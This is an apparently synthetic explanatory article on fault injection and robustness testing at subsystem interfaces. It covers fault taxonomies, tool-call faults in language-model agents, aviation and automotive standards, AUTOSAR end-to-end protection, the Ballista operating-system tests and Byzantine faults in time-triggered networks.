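# Fault injection and robustness testing at subsystem interfaces

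## Faults, interfaces and the parts of an injection test

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system and record how the rest of it responds. The method dates from the 1970s, when testers shorted connections on circuit boards to see how the hardware responded. Later software versions corrupt memory or drop network traffic. One branch leaves the components alone and tampers only with what crosses their interfaces, the points where one component passes data or control to another. Testers might alter the reading that a sensor sends to a flight computer, the reply that one web service gives another or, in experiments from 2025 and 2026, the messages between programs built on language models.

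Ordinary tests rarely reach the parts of a system that handle faults. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) explain in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* that a mechanism for tolerating faults takes faults as its input, so a test of it has to supply some. Waiting for faults to occur on their own is slow, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *When Messages Go Wrong* that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live deployment.

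Several testing methods overlap with fault injection. Robustness testing, the broadest of them, checks whether a component behaves acceptably when given invalid inputs or put under stressful conditions. Injecting faults at an interface is one way to do this. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or mangled inputs, usually to find crashes. Stress testing raises the load, or reduces memory or processing power, until performance suffers. In red-teaming, a human or automated opponent searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, whereas fault injection imitates accidental faults.

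### Fault, error and failure

Engineers mostly follow the definitions of failure, error and fault that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) give in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service that a component delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

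For example, a warehouse might have two software agents, one that tracks stock and one that buys it. The stock agent sends the purchasing agent the message "40 units left at 09:00". The purchasing agent places an order whenever fewer than 50 units remain, so this message should trigger one. If a bug in the stock agent's code adds a zero to the count, the bug is the fault and the stored count of 400 is the error. The failure occurs when the stock agent sends "400 units left at 09:00", because the wrong number then crosses the interface.

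The same message is an external fault for the purchasing agent. The figure of 400 now in its records is its error, and the order it does not place is its failure. That failure is in turn a fault for whoever has to fill customers' orders next week. More generally, Avižienis and colleagues explain that when component B receives service from component A, a failure of A is an external fault for B. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the system boundary.

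Interface testing relies on this. A tester who wants to know how the purchasing agent copes with a bad count can change 40 to 400 as the count passes between the agents, without finding or recreating the bug in the stock agent. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) inject faults at the interface because this gives more controlled and efficient experiments than tampering with the internals of the component that sends the data. However, such a test does not measure how often the stock agent actually miscounts.

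Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never become failures. The system may have redundancy, planned or accidental, that compensates for the error, or it may never use the incorrect state or may overwrite it first. If the shelf holds 300 units and the message gives 400, the purchasing agent still correctly orders nothing.

The words "adjudged or hypothesized" also deserve some attention. After a real accident, investigators have to decide which of many earlier events to call the cause, and they can disagree. In an injection experiment the tester put the initial fault there and knows what it was. (Why the system then reacted as it did can still be hard to work out.)

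### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

In the recent experiments, the two warehouse agents are language-model agents, though they could be ordinary programs with fixed rules. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. A tool call is the structured request to the other software together with the result it returns.

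Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) distinguishes hosts (the applications that contain the language model), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers (the services that offer data and tools). They exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a common text format for asking another program to do something. To use a tool, the client sends the server a request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result or an error.

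A multi-agent system consists of several such agents, usually with specialised roles, that pass work to one another. If the warehouse ran this way, the stock agent would make a tool call to a database and get back the number 40. It would pass the number on in a sentence to the purchasing agent, which would make a tool call to a supplier's ordering service. The purchase would therefore involve two tool interfaces and one interface between agents. A tool call has a prescribed structure, so software can often detect a violation. Agents frequently write to each other in free text, however, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a fault there can alter the information in a message that the receiver still processes as usual.

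The possible faults also change as the protocol changes. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), published in June, lists missing initialization notifications among the faults that testers could inject. A month later, the revision described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removed sessions and the opening handshake that included this notification. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues an identifier, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. When both sides use the new version, the missing-notification fault can no longer occur, but an agent can send back a wrong or outdated identifier.

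### Nine ways for one message to go wrong

Avižienis and colleagues divide failures first into content failures, where the information is wrong, and timing failures, where it arrives too early or too late. Iannillo and colleagues use the same division for tool calls. Zhou and colleagues use seven families, defined by what the receiving agent sees. The nine classes below are a little finer, and the warehouse message can illustrate all of them.

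Suppose the purchasing agent runs a format check on each incoming message. The check requires a quantity and a time, and the quantity must be a whole number from 0 to 500, the most the shelf can hold.

| Class of fault | What the purchasing agent gets | Does the format check catch it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Nothing | No, there is nothing to check | A timer that expects a message every morning |
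| Late | "40 units left at 09:00", at 11:30, after the supplier's 11:00 deadline | No | A timer |
| Malformed | "4O units left at 09:00", with a letter O for the zero | Yes | |
| Out of range | "-40 units left at 09:00" | Yes | |
| Incomplete | "40 units left" | Yes, because the time is a required field | |
| Plausible but wrong | "400 units left at 09:00" | No | An independent count |
| Contradictory | "40 units left at 09:00" and "90 units left at 09:00" | No, each message passes | A comparison of the two |
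| Duplicated | "40 units left at 09:00", twice | No, it passes twice | A serial number on each message |
| Stale | "40 units left at 09:00", at 16:00, although a delivery at noon brought 300 more | No | A comparison of the time with the clock |

The check stops three of the nine faults. It examines each message alone, so it misses the other six, which involve a missing message, a message's timing, or its relation to other messages or to the shelf.

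Late and stale messages are easy to confuse. A late message arrives after the receiver needed it, though its count may still be correct. A stale message carries an out-of-date count, even if it arrives without delay. For example, someone asks at 16:00 and the stock agent answers at once from a copy it made that morning. The purchasing agent needs the time in the message to notice that the count is old. If the message is also incomplete, and the missing part is "at 09:00", an agent that accepts it cannot tell an old count from a fresh one.

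The format check catches an incomplete message only if the missing part is required. The stock agent might write "40 units left at 09:00, 35 of them reserved for a customer", and the second half might be lost on the way. The rest would still pass the format check, and the purchasing agent would overestimate what it can sell by 35 units. Zhou and colleagues call this partial content, and it can occur in many ways in free text.

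Avižienis and colleagues have no separate family for contradiction in their scheme, but they call a failure inconsistent, or Byzantine, when different users of a service perceive it differently. For example, the stock agent might give the purchasing agent a figure of 40 and a sales agent a figure of 90. Neither would have reason to suspect an error until they compared the figures.

In addition to the nine cases, a tool may return an explicit error, such as a notice that the database is unavailable. This is also a failure, but it gives the receiver something to react to. The reverse is a false report of success, such as an ordering service confirming an order that it never placed. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* also counts this among the faults worth injecting, and in the table it would go under "plausible but wrong".

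The literature uses the word "silent" inconsistently. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure silent when a component delivers nothing, and "unsignaled" when it delivers a wrong result without a warning. In work on agents, "silent failure" usually means a wrong result without a warning. Zhou and colleagues use the term for runs that continue after the fault without immediate rejection or termination and then end in failure.

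These classes all describe what reaches the receiver, and the original cause may be a different kind of fault. Zhou and colleagues tested how the cause relates to what the receiver gets by disturbing the network beneath their agents. Duplicate packets did not produce duplicate messages, but software that retried a request consistently did. To test how an agent handles a repeated message, a tester therefore has to repeat the message rather than the packets.

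Most of this also applies to systems other than language models. *Using Fault Injection on the Nanosatellite Subsystems Integration Testing* (2021) models an injector on the link between a small satellite's on-board computer and its payload. The injector can pass messages through unchanged, delay a request until it times out, flip bits in an acknowledgement, or replace a response with an unexpected value.

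### How long a fault lasts

Faults also differ in persistence, which affects which remedies work. Iannillo and colleagues define three kinds of fault for tool calls. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone outside the system fixes it. A transient fault is short-lived and clears by itself. An intermittent fault comes and goes, typically in bursts.

In the warehouse, a permanent fault might be a wrong setting that multiplies every count by ten. A transient fault might be a single message lost at 09:00, with the next one arriving normally. An intermittent fault might be a wireless link that drops several messages in a row whenever the loading bay is busy. Asking again is a good response to the lost message but not to the wrong setting, which will give the purchasing agent the same wrong answer every time. With the wireless link, a second request a moment later may fall within the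 same burst of losses, and one good reply does not show that the problem is over. A test that used only transient faults would therefore overstate the robustness of an agent whose only defence is to retry.

Their injector, MCP-Injector, turns these definitions into schedules. A permanent fault, once active, strikes every matching call. A transient one strikes a single call and then resets. For an intermittent fault, the software keeps the fault in play over a random number of calls and decides at random, on each of them, whether it strikes. The random choices come from a seeded generator, so the same seed and the same sequence of tool calls give the same faults. (Readers who go back to the 2004 taxonomy should know that Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" differently, for transient physical faults and for design faults that testers cannot reliably reproduce.)

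### The four parts of an experiment

Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, worked with physical faults on prototypes of fault-tolerant computers. That is a long way from language models, but their way of describing an experiment carries over almost unchanged. It has four parts, and specialists abbreviate it to FARM:

- F, the faults that the tester injects.
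- A, the activity of the system at the time, meaning the data that exercise it and so bring the fault into play.
- R, the readouts, which are the records of how the system behaved.
- M, the measures that the tester works out from the other three.

For the purchasing agent, F might contain a single entry, which replaces 40 with 400 once in the morning message. A fault model is a full list of such entries, specifying where, when, how often and for how long each fault occurs. A would be a day's trade, with its sales, deliveries and deadlines. R would include the message as sent and as received, any question the agent asked or warning it raised, and the order it placed. One measure in M is coverage, the proportion of faults that the system handles correctly.

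People tend to overlook the activity. Changing the count to 400 stops the purchasing agent from placing an order if the true count that morning is 40, but has no visible effect if it is 300. A tester who ran the experiment only on well-stocked days would overestimate how well the agent tolerates wrong counts.

In their 1993 paper, Arlat and colleagues reduce the readouts to yes-or-no statements about whether the fault became active, whether the system signaled an error, and whether it still delivered proper service. The runs can then be sorted by the answers. If the purchasing agent never read the altered message, the run is no evidence about how it handles bad counts. Zhou and colleagues scheduled a fault in 16,200 runs and excluded the 318 that never received it from their analysis. If the agent did read the message, it might doubt the 400, ask for a recount and order correctly. It might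 also raise a warning but still fail to order, or notice nothing and fail to order.

In some runs, the agent notices nothing and the result is still correct. Arlat and colleagues found such cases hard to diagnose on real hardware, because the error may still be dormant or an unobserved mechanism may have removed it. A tally of final outcomes would count these runs as successes. The timing of events helps a little with diagnosis and provides two further measures: dormancy, the time from the injection of a fault to the first error it causes, and latency, the time from that error to its detection.

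Agent experiments also need a control for the injector itself, since software placed in the path of every message could slow or disturb the system even when it injects no faults. Iannillo and colleagues therefore ran each task with no injector, with a null injector that passed every message through unchanged, and with faults injected.

The other is an oracle, the check that decides whether a run passed or failed. In the warehouse, the oracle compares the order the agent placed with the order the true count required. Iannillo and colleagues tested open-ended tasks, which have no such answer to compare with, so they used a second language model as the judge. Because its verdicts were unstable, they had it score each completed run five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and took the median.

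## Tests required for aircraft and cars

Aircraft and car makers inject faults partly because industry standards call for it. The main standards for aircraft are DO-178C, which covers software, and ARP4754B, which covers whole aircraft and their systems. Standards for cars include ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that misjudge a situation even though nothing in them has failed.

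None of the four is a law, but an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that its product is safe. Following the aviation guidelines is an accepted way to do that. According to Aerospace America, the US Federal Aviation Administration and its counterparts elsewhere accept ARP4754 as a means of compliance. The predecessor of DO-178C had the same status from 1992, as Pothon explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012).

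### Robustness tests for aircraft

DO-178C requires software to respond correctly to abnormal inputs and conditions as well as to normal ones. It lists kinds of robustness test, and five of them matter most at interfaces. Suppose that autopilot software reads the aircraft's altitude from another computer:

- Invalid values. The tester sends an altitude of 200,000 feet.
- Abnormal start-up. The power fails for half a second in flight, and the autopilot has to restart while the other computers are already sending data.
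- Failure modes of incoming data. The tester works out how the altitude data could go wrong, for example by arriving cut short or out of order, and then sends such data.
- Exceeded time frames. A calculation that should finish every 20 milliseconds takes 30, and the tester checks that the protection against overruns responds.
- Forbidden state transitions. The tester tries to move the autopilot directly from "off" to "automatic landing", which its requirements do not allow.

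The list also includes loop counts and arithmetic overflow, which concern calculations inside the program.

*Robustness Tests Checklist Example*, a page of course notes, suggests provoking these conditions by slowing the processor's clock, taking processing time away from the program or adding network delay. It also recommends sending events too early or too late, and setting off several fault-handling routines at once. NASA similarly requires its flight software to detect corrupted, badly formatted or out-of-range commands and data, and to respond to them safely (NASA's software engineering handbook).

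DO-178C includes a note that every test, normal or robustness, must be based on a requirement. Pothon explains that the note corrected the view of some engineers that robustness tests were extras a tester could invent freely. Before anyone sends the altitude of 200,000 feet, a requirement must specify the autopilot's response, such as ignoring the value and warning the crew if it recurs. That requirement serves as the test's oracle. Cautious programming can't replace the requirement, because without one nobody has decided what the correct response is.

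DO-178C also covers configuration files that engineers can change separately from the program. According to Pothon, engineers who want to verify such a file on its own must first show that the program can handle every permitted value and withstand a file with an invalid structure. The file is therefore another interface where testers can inject faults.

Each computer may pass its software tests and still cause trouble when engineers connect it to the others. For example, the altitude computer might use a status flag to mean "value estimated", while the autopilot reads it as "value checked". SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) deals with connected systems. It replaced a 2010 version and put more emphasis on "unintended behavior". The earlier version used the term "unintended function", according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*.

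Balashova (2024) writes in *Release of ARP4754B* that, under the new version, a manufacturer's plans should describe how it will find and reduce unintended behavior. The plans should specify whether the tests take place within one system, between systems or on the whole aircraft, and whether they follow a scenario, target a particular concern or use an opportunity that arises during other work. Balashova recommends that engineers pay special attention to unsafe operating conditions when they first put systems together, such as values outside the expected range, noise on the data bus and power interruptions. She adds that the principles of development otherwise hardly changed.

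### Fault injection for cars

ISO 26262 grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. For each level, the standard rates test methods as "recommended" or "highly recommended".

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for tests of single software units at automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) A to C and highly recommends it at level D, according to Hitex's *Fault Injection and Robustness Testing* (2018). *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* reports that the standard highly recommends the method for tests of the whole system at levels C and D. Both sources describe the first edition of the standard. A second edition followed in 2018, so current projects have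 to use the ratings in that edition.

eeNews Europe gives the usual reason for injecting faults, that normal driving hardly ever triggers some safety mechanisms. Fiaccola, Tronci and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Vehicle Fault Injection*, accordingly describe the goal as checking that these mechanisms work.

In ISO 26262, "fault injection" covers more than tampering at interfaces. The standard's examples for unit tests, as quoted by the automotive software company Embitel, include corrupting variables, altering the code and changing values in the processor's registers, all of which happen inside the unit. Hitex describes the purpose as finding out whether a unit, which may be as small as a single function, can cope with a fault from outside. On this reading, even a call between functions is an interface.

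ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that can arise when no component has broken. For example, low sun behind a pedestrian can wash out the image from a camera that is working as designed, so the software reports an empty road. A list of component faults would not include this case, so developers following the standard look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, heavy rain or an unusual vehicle, and assess how the car behaves in them.

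Fault injection can still test how the car responds when the camera software misses a pedestrian. A tester can delete the pedestrian from the list of objects that the camera software passes to the braking software, then check whether radar data still make the car brake. The braking software receives the same list whether low sun or a broken chip caused the omission. The test does not measure how often low sun makes the camera software miss pedestrians, which developers have to learn from simulation and driving.

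### Tampering with a data link

To inject a fault on a link, the tester has to control what the receiver gets. The tester can cut the link and insert a device that passes messages on but alters some of them, or disconnect the real sender and let a simulator send in its place. Both methods let the tester corrupt a message, delay it, drop it, freeze it (keep sending the last value) or replay an old one. The effect depends on the link's own checks.

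ARINC 429, a link found in many airliners, has one transmitter and sends 32-bit words in one direction. Each word contains a label, a value, two status bits and a parity bit, which reveals whether an odd number of bits has changed. If the inserted device flips one bit of the altitude, the parity check fails and the receiver can reject the word. If the device also corrects the parity bit, the false altitude passes the check. Words carry no counter or time stamp, so a frozen altitude sent at the normal rate looks the same as level flight.

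AFDX, a form of Ethernet for aircraft, sends each message over two separate networks, and the receiver uses the first valid copy. Dropping one copy should therefore have no effect, so a tester has to drop both to simulate lost data. Messages also have sequence numbers, so a receiver will normally reject a replayed message. The network discards messages that fail its checksum, so a corrupted message is usually lost.

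CAN connects many of the computers in a car over a shared pair of wires. When a computer detects a damaged message, it signals an error and the sender tries again, so one flipped bit usually causes a short delay rather than a wrong value. If an extra device sends a false message, the real sender still transmits and the receivers get both messages. To drop or change one computer's messages, the tester has to disconnect that computer from the shared wires and relay its traffic through the injector.

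A test of "corrupted altitude" on AFDX may actually test missing altitude without the tester knowing, unless the tester also records what arrives at the receiver.

### A wheel-speed message with four faults

Cars often add a second layer of checks to those of the link. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that publishes common software specifications, calls this end-to-end protection. In AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024), the sender adds control data to each message, which the receiver uses to detect faults that arose on the way. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Module E2E Transformer* (2025) changed the rules for requests and replies, but the example below only needs a message sent at regular intervals.

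Suppose that a computer at the front left wheel sends the wheel's speed to the brake controller every 10 milliseconds. The car is driving steadily at 50 km/h. Each message includes the following control data, with the sizes that Lib.rs' *e2e-protection*, an open-source implementation, gives for CAN-like links:

- an identifier for this particular signal, so that the controller does not mistake another signal for it;
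- a 4-bit counter, which goes up by one with each message, from 0 to 14, and then starts again;
- an 8-bit checksum, which the sender calculates from the speed and the other control data.

Every 10 milliseconds, the brake controller checks for a new message. If one has arrived, the controller recalculates the checksum and compares it with the checksum in the message, then checks the identifier, then compares the counter with that of the previous message. A message that has not arrived by the next scheduled check counts as missing at that check.

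One bad result does not necessarily make the link unusable. Under AUTOSAR, the receiver keeps a window of recent results, and the developer sets the limits. In this example, the controller keeps the last five results and trusts the link as long as at least three are "OK" and no more than one is an "error". Only problems such as a wrong checksum or identifier count as an "error". Repeated and missing messages count as neither "OK" nor "error", but they push older "OK" results out of the window.

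The tester now injects four faults, one per run, each time starting with five "OK" results.

| Injected fault | Checksum | Counter | On time? | Result | When the controller stops trusting the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad checksum | Fails | Not checked | Yes | Error | At the second bad message |
| Frozen counter | Passes | Fails | Yes | Repeated | At the third repeat |
| Missing cycles | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | No | No new data | At the third missing message |
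| Wrong speed, 20 km/h | Passes | Passes | Yes | OK | Never |

To produce the bad checksum, the tester changes the message but keeps CAN's own checksum correct. Otherwise the receiving hardware would discard the message before AUTOSAR's check could run. Two such messages put two errors in the window, one more than the limit. AUTOSAR advises a strict response because a checksum error is rarely a false alarm and other damaged messages may have passed unnoticed. A randomly scrambled message has about a 1 in 256 chance of matching an 8-bit checksum.

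To freeze the counter, the injector holds it at 7 and recalculates the checksum, since the checksum covers the counter too. The controller accepts the first message with a 7 and marks the next ones as repeats, even if the speed in them is correct and up to date. The third repeat leaves only two "OK" results in the window.

With missing cycles, the time to detection matters. If the last good message arrives at 0 milliseconds, the checks at 10, 20 and 30 find no new message, and the controller treats the link as faulty at 30. AUTOSAR compares this detection time with the fault-tolerant time interval, the longest time a fault can be active before it creates a hazard. If that interval were 100 milliseconds, the car would have at least 70 left to respond, for example by switching off the antilock function and warning the driver. If only one message goes missing, the counter has jumped by two when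 the next one arrives. A developer can permit such a jump, in which case the controller uses the new speed.

For the wrong speed, the tester changes 50 to 20 before the sender calculates the checksum. Another method is to record messages at 20 km/h and replay them from the one whose counter comes next. The message is intact, correctly numbered and punctual, so the controller accepts it. AUTOSAR's list of detectable faults covers what can happen to a message between sender and receiver, and this speed was already wrong when the sender protected it. (Someone who deliberately forged messages could compute a valid checksum too, and the car industry has a separate security standard for that.)

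To catch the wrong speed, the controller has to compare it with other information. The sensors on the other three wheels still read 50 km/h, but one slow reading could also mean that the wheel is locking under hard braking. The antilock system would respond by releasing the brake on that wheel, which is dangerous if the reading is false. Checking the brake pedal helps distinguish the two cases, since a wheel is unlikely to lock while the driver is not braking. A limit on how fast a speed may change would catch a sudden drop from 50 to 20 km/h, but not a reading that drifts down over a second or two.

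Comparison fails when the other sources are wrong in the same way. A wrong tyre size in the car's settings would distort all four wheel speeds equally. On ice, an all-wheel-drive car can spin all four wheels, and the sensors then report the wheel speeds correctly while the car moves much more slowly. ISO 21448 covers this last case because no component has failed. Wrong but plausible sensor values cause the same difficulty in aircraft, and contributed to the accidents of Qantas Flight 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX.

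### Faults that nobody listed

If the brake controller passes these tests, the manufacturer has evidence that it meets particular requirements for particular faults, such as that it stops trusting the link by the third missing message. The tests do not show what proportion of real faults the protection would catch. *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011) found that AUTOSAR described its protection schemes in detail but gave only limited information about their coverage. The 2024 specification leaves it to the user to show that the chosen scheme is good enough, given the bit error rate, the number of computers on the network and similar factors.

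The list of faults will also be incomplete. NASA's handbook explains that engineers cannot feasibly list all the potential causes of abnormal behavior while writing requirements, and advises them to look for more in the source code, system models and the logs of earlier tests. An article in Semiconductor Engineering on aircraft electronics raises the question of when robustness testing is complete, since nobody can find and test every abnormal condition. DO-178C's rule about requirements gives each test a clear pass or fail, but a fault that nobody thought of has no requirement and therefore no test. ARP4754B's attention to unintended behavior partly fills this gap.

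The checks on the wheel-speed message can miss a delay that grows gradually. AUTOSAR lists delay among the faults that the counter can detect, and the counter does detect a sudden long delay. But if an overloaded relay holds each message 1 millisecond longer than the one before, the messages arrive in order every 11 milliseconds instead of every 10. About one check in eleven finds no new message, and the rest find a correct checksum and the next number in the sequence. The window always contains at least four "OK" results, so the controller continues to treat the link as valid.

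After a little over two seconds, the reported speeds are 200 milliseconds old. The delay makes no difference at a steady 50 km/h, but in an emergency stop that slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, the reported speed would be almost 6 km/h too high. None of the four injected faults would have exposed the delay, but a time stamp in each message would, if the two computers' clocks agree.

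## Laboratory experiments on operating systems, vehicle networks and driving software

Laboratory researchers can choose faults more freely than engineers certifying a product, because they only want to find out how a system fails. Four experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, injected faults into operating systems, a vehicle network, robots and self-driving cars. Most of the software tested is obsolete, so the exact failure rates now matter less than how the researchers chose their faults and how that choice affected the results.

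### Ballista: bad arguments for operating systems

A program uses its operating system's services by calling functions. To read from a file, for example, it calls the function `read` and passes three arguments: the file, a place in memory for the data, and the number of bytes to read. The call is an interface, and a program with a bug can pass almost any values through it.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Ballista, a tool that makes such calls automatically, with a mix of good and bad arguments. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (*Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, 1998) used it to test ten operating systems that offer POSIX, a standard set of functions for Unix-like systems.

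The researchers tested up to 233 functions on each system. Writing separate tests for every function would have been slow, so they wrote test values for each type of argument. The 233 functions use only 20 types, and 190 values covered them all. For whole numbers, the values included 0, 1, -1 and the largest number the machine can store. For memory addresses, they included a null address and the address of memory the program had already freed. For files, they included one open only for writing and one deleted after the program opened it.

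Ballista then tries the values in combination. For a `read` call, it has 13 values for the file, 15 for the memory buffer and 16 for the length, which makes 3,120 tests. For the seven functions with more than 5,000 combinations, the tool ran a pseudo-random sample of 5,000. When Kropp and colleagues compared such samples with the full set, the failure rates differed by less than one percentage point. The whole suite took about three hours on a workstation.

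Some test values include setup and cleanup code. The code for "file open for reading" creates a file, writes data to it and opens it, then deletes it after the test. A single call can therefore test a function in a state that a real program would reach only after several calls.

Valid test values matter as much as invalid ones. On several systems, the function `write` returns normally if the length is zero, whatever the other arguments are, presumably because there is nothing to write. If the length is valid and the memory address is empty, it crashes the program. A tester who used only unusual lengths such as zero would have missed the crash.

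Kropp and colleagues had no specification of the correct response to each of as many as 92,658 tests, so their oracle was that a function should neither crash nor hang, a requirement that suits almost any function. They graded the failures on CRASH, a five-level scale named after the initials of its levels, which they took from an earlier paper by Koopman, Sung and colleagues, *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*.

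| Level | What happens | Could Ballista detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole operating system crashes or hangs | Yes |
| Restart | The program that made the call hangs | Yes, with a timer |
| Abort | The program that made the call ends abnormally | Yes, by asking the operating system |
| Silent | The call reports no error although it should have | No |
| Hindering | The call reports the wrong error | No |

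Depending on the operating system, between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least one test, and nearly all the failures were aborts. The average failure rate ranged from 9.99% on AIX, IBM's version of Unix, to 22.69% on QNX, a system for embedded computers. The researchers calculated the percentage of failed tests for each function and gave every function equal weight in the average, so that a function with thousands of tests would not outweigh one with ten. Pooling all the tests would have given about 18% for AIX and 31% for QNX.

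An ordinary program could crash the whole machine with a single call to `munmap` on Irix, `mmap` on HP-UX or `setpgid` on LynxOS. The HP-UX machine restarted by itself, but the Irix machine needed a manual restart. Koopman and DeVale (2000), in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, extended the tests to 15 systems and again found crashes from single calls. By the end of the project, the researchers had tested 30 systems, including several versions of Windows, and found 57 functions that could crash an operating system with a single call.

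One missing check can cause hundreds of failed tests, so these percentages don't measure the number of bugs. They also don't predict how often a system will fail in normal use, because programs call some functions constantly and others almost never. Two functions on Digital Unix, `longjmp` and `siglongjmp`, failed every test, but they are designed to jump to whatever address the program supplies, and POSIX does not require them to handle a bad one safely.

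In another respect the rates are too low, because a function that returned a wrong answer without reporting an error would have passed. Ballista also tested one call at a time, and some failures occur only after more than one call. On an older version of Digital Unix, two or three tests in a row appeared to crash the system through the function `mq_receive`. Kropp and colleagues suspected that one call had damaged the system's internal state and a later call had run into the damage, or that the first error took some time to show.

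### When healthy computers disagree about one signal

Each Ballista call had a single receiver, but on a network several computers can receive the same transmission and disagree about what it contained. Avižienis and colleagues call such a failure "Byzantine", a term that goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In the paper, generals surrounding a city must agree by messenger whether to attack. Some of them may be traitors who tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat, but a Byzantine fault in a computer need not involve malice.

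Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that a group exchanging unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. Such a network therefore needs at least four computers to tolerate a fault in one of them.

To see why three are too few, suppose that computer A tells computers B and C whether to brake, and that B and C then tell each other what they heard. Consider two situations:

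- A is faulty. It tells B to brake and C not to. C honestly passes on what it heard.
- C is faulty. A tells both of them to brake, but C claims that A said not to.

B receives "brake" from A and "don't brake" from C whether A or C is faulty, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If C is faulty, B has to brake, because A is healthy and sent that command. B therefore also has to brake when A is faulty. C likewise has to follow A's command in case B is faulty. So when A is faulty and sends them different commands, B brakes and C does not, although both are healthy.

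A fourth computer, D, breaks the tie. If A sends B and C an order to brake but sends D an order not to, the three exchange the orders they received. Each then has two votes for braking and one against, so all three brake. If A works correctly but D misreports the order to brake, B and C still each have two votes for braking. With more faulty computers, the group needs more computers and more rounds of exchange. Unforgeable signatures would make the problem easier, because C could show B the contradictory order that A had signed.

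Kevin Driscoll and colleagues explain in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003) that a broken circuit can easily cause two receivers to read the same signal differently. Computers represent 0 and 1 by voltages, and a damaged transmitter can put out a voltage about halfway between them. Because no two receivers have exactly the same threshold, one may read a 0 and another a 1. Similarly, a message that arrives at the very edge of its permitted time may be on time by one computer's clock and late by another's. Engineers call such signals slightly off specification. A checksum doesn't reliably prevent the disagreement, because the check may pass at some receivers and fail at others.

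Such signals were a problem for TTP/C, a communication protocol for cars and aircraft. TTP/C is part of the time-triggered architecture, which Kopetz and Bauer's *The Time-Triggered Architecture* describes as a framework for dependable systems. All the computers, or nodes, share a fault-tolerant clock, which they use to coordinate their messages and detect errors promptly.

Bauer, Kopetz and Puschner (2001), in *Assumption coverage under different failure modes in the time-triggered architecture*, state that the protocol depends on every fault being either a reception fault, where a receiver has trouble receiving, or a consistent send fault, where a sender goes wrong in the same way for every receiver. A borderline signal fits neither description, because the sender is at fault but the receivers disagree.

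The protocol's safeguards can then remove the wrong node. Suppose node A sends a message slightly too late, and B and C accept it while D rejects it. D's record of which nodes are working now differs from the others' records, and the protocol forces any node whose record differs from the majority's to restart. D therefore restarts although it is healthy, while A keeps running and may send another late message.

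*Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2003) compared two ways of wiring the nodes together. In the bus layout, all the nodes share one line, while in the star layout, each node has its own connection to a central star coupler, which passes its messages on to the others.

The researchers injected faults by using software to corrupt a node's data and by exposing hardware to heavy ions, fast charged particles that disturb a chip's circuits when they hit it. Experimenters can't control which circuit each particle hits or when, so runs are hard to repeat exactly. But the particles can reach parts of a chip that software can't, and may cause signals that nobody would have thought to include in a fault model.

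On the bus, some injections caused errors to spread from the faulty node to others. Ademaj and colleagues repeated the same experiments on the star and saw no errors spread.

The coupler helps because it stands between a faulty node and all the receivers. It can block a bad signal or pass on a clean one, so every receiver gets the same thing. This is consistent with the 3f + 1 result, whose proof applies to members that can send different messages to different receivers. The coupler prevents nodes from doing that. However, a coupler that sent a borderline signal would bring the problem back. Ademaj and colleagues describe the star as guaranteeing consistency whatever a single node does. That guarantee has to come from the coupler's design, since even a long series of injections without a failure could miss a fault that gets through.

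### Robot software

Ballista's method cannot be applied directly to robots. A robot that has just started up may ignore a bad message because it is still waiting for its sensors. Once it is moving, it continually corrects its course using new measurements, so a tester preparing messages in advance would have to predict how each measurement depends on the robot's last movement.

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that deals with this by changing messages between the components of a running robot. The tool, Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), takes its bad values from a dictionary, as Ballista does, and applies them by rules such as "between second 12 and second 14, set the speed in every message from the wheel controller to -1". It chooses the times at random. All other messages pass through unchanged,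 so the robot starts up and drives as usual until the tool injects the fault.

Talk slides by Koopman (2018) show a test setup for a ground vehicle in which an injector alters selected messages on the CAN network, while a separate monitor reads the traffic and checks whether the vehicle breaks any safety rule. Relaying the traffic through an injector turns the shared bus into a star, so the test network differs from the real one. The experiments on TTP/C suggest that this difference can affect results for faults that depend on the wiring.

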